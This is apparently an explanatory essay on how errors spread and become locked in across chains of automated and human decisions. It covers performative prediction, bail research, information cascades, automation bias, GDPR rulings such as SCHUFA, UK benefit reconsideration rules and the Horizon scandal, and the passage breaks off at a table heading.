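They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution acts on that model. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

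PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model, so an institution that checks only whether retraining changes anything will conclude that the model is finished.

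Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe an imaginary lender with two equally large groups of borrowers, who would default at rates of 60% and 40% if the lender treated them alike. The lender sets each group's interest rate based on its predicted default rate. That interest rate raises the group's actual default rate by 0.3 percentage points for every point the prediction is above 50%, and lowers it by the same amount for every point below.

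If the lender predicts 60% and 40%, the real rates become 63% and 37%. When it retrains on these figures and adjusts its interest rates, the real rates become 63.9% and 36.1%. With further retraining, they settle at 64.3% and 35.7%.

| Model | Predicted default rates | Resulting default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for both groups | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
| Performatively stable | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% |
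| Performatively optimal (lowest squared error) | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% |

The stable model widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to almost 29, yet an auditor who compared its predictions with what happened would find a perfect match. The performatively optimal model widens the gap further by exaggerating the difference between the groups, which makes their outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to predictive error here, so a public body that cares about defaults would need a different objective.

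A stable model can also be a bad one, as measured by predictive loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In one version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. An institution that starts at θ = 1, one of the two best settings, will retrain to 0.75, then to about 0.56, and so on toward 0, the worst setting. Each new model does better than the previous one when the institution tests both on the latest data, but using the new model changes the data again.

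Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears his own opinions repeated and cannot tell whether they would seem reasonable elsewhere. They designed their example to prove that this problem is possible, but the problem may be rare. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved losses, stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that predictions can also make themselves false. If a patrol deters the burglaries that the software forecast, a sound forecast will look wrong. How much these effects matter for a given system depends on how strongly its decisions affect outcomes, which only field evidence can establish.

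### What pretrial detention does to a case

Some of the best evidence comes from US bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Judges tend to detain people with more serious cases, so simply comparing detained and released defendants would be misleading. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem by using the near-random assignment of bail judges. Some judges detain more people than others, so similar defendants face different chances of jail depending on which judge they get. Comparing what later happens to defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges can reveal the effect of detention, provided that bail judges do not influence the case in other ways. The method measures this effect for borderline defendants, whom some judges would detain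 and others would release.

Dobbie and colleagues linked court files from Philadelphia and Miami to tax records and found that detention significantly increased the probability of conviction, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Release after the bail hearing reduced the probability of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points and of a guilty plea by 10.8 points, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Detention also reduced formal employment and the receipt of government benefits tied to work and taxes. The results fit the explanation that jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations and that a conviction then makes it harder to find a regular job.

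Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime. This means that detention can add a conviction to a person's record without making the person more likely to offend overall. If a later judge or a statistical risk score counts that conviction as a sign of danger, the first detention will have produced some of the evidence for the next one.

In *Distortion of Justice*, Stevenson (2016) also used differences between magistrates and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, compared with an average conviction rate of 50%. Almost all of the increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, diverted from prosecution or had their charges dropped. Their convictions are the most misleading as confirmation that the judge was right to detain them.

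The evidence on prison sentences is less settled. Laufer's undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2019), analysed Philadelphia court records and found signs that incarceration leads to further convictions even after controlling for known risk factors. This does not necessarily contradict the null result for pretrial detention, since a sentence is a different decision and a conviction is an imperfect measure of crime. All three studies examined how a decision affects what happens next, but none tested whether courts then treat people more harshly as a result, which would complete the loop.

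### Types of feedback loop, and when they weaken

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and distinguishes five feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Members of a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college |
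| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles change a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | A person's recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases are available for training or testing | A lender gets repayment data only from people it accepted |

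One decision can start several feedback loops. A loan refusal may make it harder for a person to repay later debts, discourage her neighbours from applying and leave the lender with no data on whether she would have repaid. Each loop needs a different remedy. Better sampling, for example, can fill gaps in the training data but will not lower an interest rate that causes defaults.

Loops can also correct errors. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommendation system underestimated how much one group of users liked an item, but the underestimate disappeared as the system kept updating each user's record with accurate click data. A sampling loop in the same set of simulations had the opposite effect. Users who received no recommendation left the platform, and the less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

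The model loop disappears when outcomes reach the training data regardless of the decision. A tax office that receives wage reports from every employer can compare them with all tax returns, including those it never selected for review. The US unemployment audits that Young and colleagues analysed also include a random sample of denied claims, so they can reveal wrongful refusals that the state's ordinary records would miss. A rule-based program such as the SVB's child benefit system has no model loop because it does not retrain on its past decisions. But its refusals can still change a family's finances, and officials may use its output to judge whether the rules work.

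Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. Total hours in detention fell by 43%. The rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points and the rate of rearrest before trial by 0.7 points, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. Albright did not test for a feedback loop, but the programme let courts observe outcomes that detention would have hidden. These outcomes suggest that detention had prevented some missed hearings and, at most, few new arrests.

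More complete data would not solve the problem of performative predictions. A lender could learn how many of the people it normally refuses would repay by lending to a random sample of them. But if it charged them all a high interest rate because it expected them to default, the higher payments would cause some of the defaults, and the results would overstate the risk of lending to them on ordinary terms.

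## Why later reviewers follow earlier decisions

When someone objects to a decision, the new reviewer normally knows what the previous reviewer decided and may have little else to go on, though the objector usually hopes for a fresh look at the case. Even a reviewer with good evidence of her own can have sound reasons to set that evidence aside.

### Information cascades

Later reviewers can come to follow earlier decisions through an informational cascade, in which a person does best to copy the people before her, whatever her own evidence indicates. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled these cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. One of their examples is a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections has reason to reject it too, because he can't judge its quality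 perfectly and the earlier referees presumably saw something wrong with it. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model, also published in 1992.

Suppose several officials decide in turn whether a claimant is eligible for a benefit. Before any review, she is as likely to be eligible as not. Each official examines the case independently and forms a private impression, which is right two times in three. Officials see the earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them, and all want to decide correctly.

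By Bayes' rule, an impression that the claimant is eligible doubles the odds of eligibility, and an impression that she is ineligible halves them. After f impressions in favour and a against,

odds of eligibility = 2^(f − a).

The first official follows her own impression, so the second can infer it from her decision. If his impression matches hers, he makes the same decision. If it doesn't, both decisions are equally likely to be right, and by assumption he follows his own impression.

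If both officials grant the benefit, the odds of eligibility are 4 to 1. If the third official's own impression is that the claimant is ineligible, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours a grant, so she grants the benefit anyway. She would have granted it with the opposite impression too, so her decision adds no information, and the fourth official faces the same odds of 4 to 1. Every later official will also grant the benefit. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way.

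If the first two officials disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9, and they disagree the rest of the time. The share of cascades that are wrong is

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

On average, only 3.6 officials use their own evidence before a cascade begins, so the hundredth official is wrong about 20% of the time. If 101 officials instead voted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

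The one-in-five figure depends on how officials break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper assumed they toss a coin, which makes two cascades in seven wrong because the second official's agreement is then weaker evidence. Better evidence makes wrong cascades much rarer. If each impression were right 90% of the time and officials followed their own impression in a tie, only about 1.2% of cascades would be wrong.

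Decision chains easily meet the theory's condition that reviewers see earlier results without the evidence behind them, because a grant or refusal fits into a database field and the reasons for it often don't. In a later review of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that when everyone also sees their predecessors' evidence, accuracy keeps rising towards certainty. They also note that people who can observe others have less reason to spend effort or money gathering their own evidence. An official with a long queue may not form their own impression of a file that already contains a decision.

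However, a cascade is a weak form of lock-in. Suppose that after a hundred grants, an audit that is right two times in three publicly indicates that the claimant is ineligible. The odds that the claimant is eligible fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so an official whose own impression also points to ineligibility is back at even odds and refuses. Cascades therefore explain how an error can get past many reviewers better than they explain why it survives once someone has exposed it. Real officials may be harder to sway than those in the model, because they may treat a hundred matching decisions as a hundred pieces of evidence when only the first two added any.

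### When deference becomes automation bias

The officials in a cascade weigh their own evidence correctly, whereas people with automation bias trust the machine, often without looking at the evidence against its advice. Green (2022) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

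Green cites a study of the London police's use of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Other research that he reviews found that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explaining how a system reached its result can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

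People can also trust a machine too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The paper notes that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. Algorithm aversion has appeared mostly in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Decision chains include both diagnosis, such as checking whether a recorded income is correct, and forecasting, such as predicting whether a family will neglect a child next year. Research on automation bias in cockpits may therefore apply better to checks of income records than to risk scores.

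People can also correct their own mistakes by following a machine. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), only 12% of physicians initially chose the right course for a patient who needed aspirin and an emergency referral, and many of the gains in accuracy after AI assistance came on that question. Because error in a chain depends on whether people defer less when the machine is wrong, a high rate of agreement alone does not establish bias.

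### A note at the emergency department

An early label can influence professionals even when it comes from a person. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs.

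Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for risk factors such as earlier clots, recent surgery and a fast heartbeat.

| Adjusted outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
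| Given a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row helps to distinguish bias from rational deference. If the note had been good evidence against an embolism, fewer of the patients with that note should have had one. Ly and colleagues found no significant difference, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Doctors seem to have tested less because of a note that was of little use in predicting an embolism.

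The difference in emergency diagnoses rests on very few patients, while hundreds underlie the difference in testing. The unadjusted rate of 0.05% among roughly 4,400 labelled visits is about two patients, compared with about eleven if the rate for the other visits had applied. Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that patients who blamed their heart failure may have told both the nurse and the doctor, in which case the doctor would have been following the patient rather than the note. They do not know whether later diagnosis harmed anyone, and they expect the note's influence to explain only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

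*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates two effects that an early label might have. Anchoring is giving too much weight to an initial piece of information, while confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for and how they judge it. The lower testing rate looks at least partly like confirmation bias, since the doctors collected different evidence. This is the more troublesome effect for later reviewers, because a colleague who could reconsider an underweighted test result in the file has no result to reconsider if the test was never ordered.

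### Green's case against human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green collected 41 documents that require it for government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk assessment tools in the United States. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
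|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by automated means | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines this precisely, and its usual ingredients either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

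The usual requirements for meaningful input are the authority to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and attention to all the relevant information. US judges who use risk assessments already have that authority. According to the studies Green cites, they often use it to detain people the tool recommends releasing, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

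Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate, which would matter even if oversight worked some of the time. An agency that doubts a tool's accuracy may promise that a person will make the final decision, and then adopt the tool without resolving those doubts.

Green illustrates this with a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial statistical score for the risk of rearrest, when sentencing, if they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only to support sentences they would have chosen anyway. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it must change some sentences, and the court's worries about its accuracy then fully apply.

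Oversight can also shift blame from the people who introduce a system to the people who use it. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the way officers had used the match. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

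A signature from someone who never examined the case can also mislead later reviewers in a decision chain. A reviewer may take it as a second opinion and see two matching decisions where there was only one. In the cascade model, two matching decisions are enough to make her ignore her own evidence.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review and approval before the system goes into use. He does not conclude that governments should remove people or ban all algorithms. His counts describe what documents emphasise, not how offices apply them, and ten of the documents concern US risk tools that he chose because they were controversial. His argument therefore rests mainly on his reading of the research about human judgment, which includes one substantial exception.

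### When staff rejected the scores

The exception comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child would be removed from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

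A technical fault then fed wrong values into some of the calculations, often zeros instead of the recorded values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did through the end of 2017. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores for an experiment would have been unethical because the cases involved real children.

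Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it wrongly marked as mandatory. They handled the screen's errors better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Later events supported these choices, as the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

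Staff responded less to scores that were too high than to scores that were too low. Outside the highest range, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. They were therefore better at avoiding omission errors than commission errors, which left families with inflated scores less protected than children whose danger the tool had missed. But deference cannot explain all of the 57%, because staff investigated about 45% of all reports and some wrongly marked cases may have deserved a visit anyway.

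The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, since a correctly computed prediction can still be wrong about a child. The data on services have the selective labels problem because they cover only families whom staff chose to investigate. Overrides don't always improve decisions, either. Osoba and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same tool in which caseworkers overrode its risk estimates more often than was justified.

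Green mentions the Allegheny result but contrasts it with research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Working conditions may explain part of the disagreement. The call workers could hear the allegation and look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well. They add that the tool gave no reasons for its scores, and a list of reasons might have exposed the fault or discouraged staff from checking the records.

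Adding a human reviewer would probably help much less where Dutch officials must use the official income figure, because they cannot act on doubts about it.

### Language models that review other models' work

An agency might use one language model to summarise a file, another to draft a decision from the summary and a third to check the draft. If the summary contains a wrong date, the drafting model may repeat it, and a checking model that is given only the summary and the draft cannot catch the error. In a cascade in the strict sense, reviewers disregard their own evidence to follow earlier decisions, but here the checking model has no evidence of its own.

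A later model can also correct an earlier one. If it receives the original letters, it can compare the date in the summary with the date on the letter. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so reliably, and the answer may differ between tasks and models.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested advice from only one product, but its design would also suit an experiment on a chain of models. The study used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, and physicians determined the right level of urgency. It tested whether an anchoring statement, an obstacle to getting care, or the patient's race or sex shifted the recommendation. Each case served as its own control, so the comparison isolated the effect of the added detail. To test a chain, researchers could give a model the same file with a correct summary, a wrong summary or no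 summary, and compare the results.

A test of a checking model would need to measure both the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces. Suppose that 5% of summaries are wrong, and that the model corrects 60% of these but introduces an error into 4% of the correct ones. The original errors fall to 2% of all summaries, but the new errors affect 3.8%, so the total rises from 5% to 5.8%. A test that used only wrong summaries would make this model look like a valuable safeguard.

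The people who use these systems also decide how much to verify. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that each person can sensibly save effort by delegating to AI while the group's shared standards of evidence decline. The argument is not based on observations of workplaces, but it fits a familiar office problem in which everyone assumes that someone else has read the file.

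### When every reviewer uses the same tool

A second opinion is most useful when it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when competing organisations lose this benefit by sharing one algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

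A simplified version has one outstanding candidate. A human evaluator identifies her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time. If she is missed, she is ranked too low for either firm to hire her. The human evaluators' mistakes are independent of each other and of the algorithm's.

| Method | Chance that either firm hires her | Each firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | 40% |
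| Both use human evaluators | 84% | 42% |
| One uses the algorithm and the other an evaluator | 92% | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with the evaluator |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, since 40% is more than 36% and 56% is more than 42%. Both therefore adopt it and end up with worse results than if both had used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, even without an unusual shock that makes the algorithm fail. But in the simplified version, an algorithm that recognised the candidate more than 84% of the time would do better than two human evaluators even if both firms used it. The proof does not establish how often real employers are in the harmful range.

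Public agencies do not usually compete for claimants, but independent judgment is still valuable in appeals. Suppose a statistical model or a language model approves 80% of eligible claimants, and the reviewer runs the same model on the same file. The review will mostly repeat the original refusals, with some random variation if the system is a language model. A human reviewer who approves only 60% of eligible claimants, but whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would raise the share of eligible claimants who eventually receive the benefit to 92%. She would also grant some claims that the model had rightly refused, so the agency would have to weigh those payments against the wrongful refusals she corrects. She would need to form her view before seeing the model's answer, or her mistakes might no longer be independent.

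## How legal rules make an early decision final

If someone asks for an independent second opinion after a decision has become final, even proof that the decision was wrong may not be enough to reopen it.

### Why the law closes cases

There are good reasons to limit how long a decision can be challenged. If neighbours could challenge a building permit forever, its holder could never safely start building. Memories fade and offices throw away files, so a late review may be less accurate than an early one. Courts and agencies also have limited time. An agency that makes a million decisions a year and allows six weeks for objections has about 115,000 decisions open to challenge at any moment. If it allowed ten years, it would have ten million.

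In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not, in principle, require an authority to reopen a final decision, and gave legal certainty as the reason. The case concerned a Dutch poultry exporter that had lost in the highest competent Dutch court before an EU ruling on a similar dispute suggested that it should have won. The Court made an exception under strict conditions, including that the company had already taken its case to a court of last instance. People who accept a decision because they trust the authority don't meet that condition.

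The Dutch tax administration used to tax savings and investments on an assumed return, even when the owner had earned much less. In December 2021 the country's Supreme Court ruled that this violated savers' human rights, but in May 2022 it held that people whose assessments had already become final were not entitled to a reduction. This is lock-in in the strict sense, because the assessments stood even though the court had declared the rule unlawful. Two savers with identical accounts could therefore pay different amounts of tax if only one had objected within six weeks.

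### When the deadline passes before the harm appears

Time limits are based on the assumption that a person who receives a decision can tell whether it is worth contesting. In a chain of decisions, the damage from an early one may appear only at a later one.

Suppose the Dutch tax administration sends a woman an income tax assessment on 1 March that overstates her income by €6,000. Because of her deductions and credits she owes almost no extra tax, so she ignores the mistake. Her six weeks to object end on 12 April. On 1 June another agency uses the official income figure to calculate her rent allowance and demands €1,500 back. She can still object to that demand, but the agency must use the figure it received, and the assessment that set the figure became final seven weeks earlier.

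Dutch law still allows the tax inspector to lower her income tax assessment on request for up to five years, although a later court ruling is normally not a sufficient ground. But the letter she received is about rent, so she first has to find out that the error began with the tax assessment.

People who do not have to file a tax return have one advantage, because their time to object starts only when another agency uses their income figure and the harm appears. Extending this rule to everyone would solve the timing problem, but no income figure would ever be fully settled, because a new agency might use it years later.

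### Which link counts as "the decision"

Data protection law offers a different route, which does not depend on deadlines for objecting. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both public bodies and companies. Its Article 22 (UK version reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that legislation authorises. In those cases, a person may still have safeguards such as the right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

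A court applying the article has to know which step in a process is the decision. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identified five complications in processes with several stages. All five can arise in an imaginary benefits office that gives 1,000 applicants a statistical score, automatically refuses the 300 with the lowest scores and sends the other 700 to an official.

- The office can truthfully say that people decide most cases, yet 300 applicants received a decision from a computer alone.
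- It is unclear whether the decision is the score, the refusal rule that uses it, or the official's signature.
- The score might harm any of the applicants but actually harms only some, and a court could judge its significance either way.
- However careful the official is, she cannot approve anyone whom the computer has already removed.
- If lawyers concentrate on her final step, they may overlook the earlier one that did most of the work.

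The 300 are in the same position as the eligible movers whom the registration office turned away in the earlier example.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) reviewed GDPR cases from courts and regulators and concluded that "solely" automated processing can sometimes include human involvement. In December 2023, the Court of Justice's first ruling on Article 22 treated an earlier step in the chain as the decision.

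The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates statistical credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the company for information about the score and asked it to delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

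The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because responsibility for the decision would fall on the lender, which could not explain the score, and not on SCHUFA, which could.

SCHUFA resolves Binns and Veale's question about where to locate the decision, at least for scores of this kind. It also partly addresses upstream steps that leave a later person little choice. The court did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A lender that follows a score in 95% of cases may be deferring to it or independently agreeing with it. The ruling concerned a probability about a person's future behaviour, so it less clearly applies to a rule-based output such as the Dutch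 official income figure. An agency that is legally bound to use a figure draws on it as strongly as possible, but the legislation that imposes the duty might also bring the processing within an exception.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against her interests. The ruling makes it easier to find an error made earlier in the chain, though a person still has to know which company to ask.

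Legislators have been moving towards permitting more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced the UK version of the article. The new rules generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

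The UK Act defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. A court could therefore examine an upstream score, but SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says in *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?* that organisations must still follow the general data protection principles when their decisions fall outside the article. It is now reviewing that guidance. An inaccurate record may therefore be unlawful even when a person signed the decision, but correcting the record does not by itself reopen a benefit refusal once the deadline for challenging it has passed.

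### A review that has to come first

In UK social security, a claimant usually cannot appeal to a tribunal until she has asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at its decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. *Not finding fault*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), explains that the right of appeal does not arise until a decision maker has considered whether to revise the decision. A quick internal correction can avoid a hearing, but the rule also gives the body that made the mistake control over access to the tribunal.

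According to DWP's *ADM memo 13/25* (2025), a claimant can ask for reconsideration on any ground during the first 13 months, though in practice she needs an extension after the first month. After 13 months, she must rely on one of a few listed grounds, mainly "official error", which means a mistake by officials to which nobody outside the department materially contributed. An error of law does not count if only a later court or tribunal ruling revealed it, so a claimant may be unable to benefit from such a ruling, as with the Dutch savings tax.

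The DWP once held that if it refused to accept a late request to revise a decision, the claimant had no right of appeal. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law from the First-tier Tribunal, rejected this in 2017. Garden Court Chambers' *Upper tribunal rules DWP wrong to deny appeals over refused benefits* reports that the Upper Tribunal considered the alternative, judicial review, a poorer remedy than a tribunal that could hear the whole case, and found that closing off appeals would defeat the purpose of the system. Claimants could therefore appeal to the First-tier Tribunal after any refusal to revise.

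*(1) TR (2) GD v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), decided by three Upper Tribunal judges, dealt with requests made after 13 months. In these cases, the First-tier Tribunal can hear an appeal only if the DWP has considered a request raising something that could be an official error or another listed ground. The substance of the request matters, so the claimant doesn't have to use the right label. But a claimant who writes only that the award was too low may have no right of appeal, even if they are correct. After the ruling, the DWP gave its staff examples of invalid applications.

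The requirement can block a claimant's appeal even when the review has taken place. In April 2024 the DWP replaced one man's award of universal credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, with a new decision. He appealed, but the First-tier Tribunal struck out his appeal because it found no mandatory reconsideration. He appealed again, with the support of the DWP's own representative, and the Upper Tribunal found that the only possible conclusion was that the DWP had reconsidered the decision. He then had to start again before a different First-tier Tribunal, which would consider for the first time whether the decision itself was wrong.

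The Upper Tribunal's *GB v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* concerned a woman whose universal credit had not included her housing costs since about July 2020. The DWP disputed that her appeal was valid. The Upper Tribunal ruled that it was, because the department had been able to reconsider a decision from about July 2022 and had confirmed that it did not want to change it. The tribunal sent the case back for a hearing on whether the missing housing costs resulted from official error. In both cases, the claimants had to win a procedural argument before anyone could examine the payments in dispute.

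A claimant's own mistake makes correction harder. In *KU v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a couple's award did not include the extra amount for carers because they had given incorrect information about their caring responsibilities. They applied late for a revision, the DWP refused to extend the time limit, and the First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal. The Upper Tribunal found that the First-tier Tribunal had applied the wrong regulation, which stopped it from considering what the claimant had not known. A specialist tribunal had confused two sets of rules on late applications, so it would be unreasonable to expect claimants to tell them apart.

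Deadlines are even harder to manage when one benefit depends on another, as in the Upper Tribunal's *PW v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. Mrs W received carer's allowance for looking after her husband, who received disability living allowance. His award ended on 1 October 2019, and the DWP ended hers six days later. The department did not decide on his award of personal independence payment, the newer disability benefit, until May 2020. By then the usual one-month limit for contesting the end of her allowance had long passed. She appealed in March 2021, and the department completed its mandatory reconsideration that November, after the tribunal prompted it.

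Toth reports in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules* that 74% of the personal independence payment appeals that reach a tribunal succeed. Benefit appeals take nine months on average, and 129,000 cases are waiting. People with strong cases are more likely to continue to a tribunal, so 74% is not the error rate of all decisions, but it does show that a refusal on reconsideration is poor evidence that the original decision was right.

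A chance to object before the decision takes effect would prevent some of these disputes. Inside Housing's *DWP's direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit 'unlawful', High Court rules* describes a case in which a housing association told the DWP that a tenant owed rent. The DWP began paying the landlord his housing money and part of his other benefits without asking him. He was withholding rent in a dispute that the landlord knew about, but DWP guidance allowed staff to grant landlords' requests for direct payment "without further investigation". A review could take 50 days or more, long enough for at least one further monthly deduction. The High Court held that the process was unfair because tenants had no chance to respond first.

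### The burden of correction

All these claimants had to do a great deal of work to correct, or try to correct, an official decision. Widlak and Peeters call this work the burden of correction and distinguish it from the burden of consequence, the harm the error causes in the meantime.

The burden grows when decisions form a chain. In the case of the wrongly registered car, correcting the registration would still have left the woman with debts that several organisations had imposed under their own rules and deadlines. Esther, the frequent traveller, faced a similar problem because her parking permit and her right to vote came from different parts of government.

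The burden can make it rational not to contest an error. Suppose a wrong income figure costs someone €300 at each of four agencies, and contesting any one decision costs her €400 in advice and lost wages. She would lose €100 on every objection, so she contests none of them and loses €1,200. If one successful objection at the source corrected all four decisions, she would gain €800. Each agency may conclude from the lack of objections that its decision was right.

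A letter challenging a decision may take a salaried employee with tidy files an evening, and someone with poor literacy or a serious illness several weeks. People with complicated lives suffer most of the errors and are often the least able to challenge them. Free legal advice helps, but it does not extend a deadline that has already passed.

### Horizon: from a shortfall to a conviction

The British Post Office scandal is the best-known example of a chain in which legal finality made a computer error hard to correct. Subpostmasters run local branches as independent contractors. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional transaction software and used no statistical score or language model. It calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and bugs could make that figure wrong.

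| Link | Input | Result |
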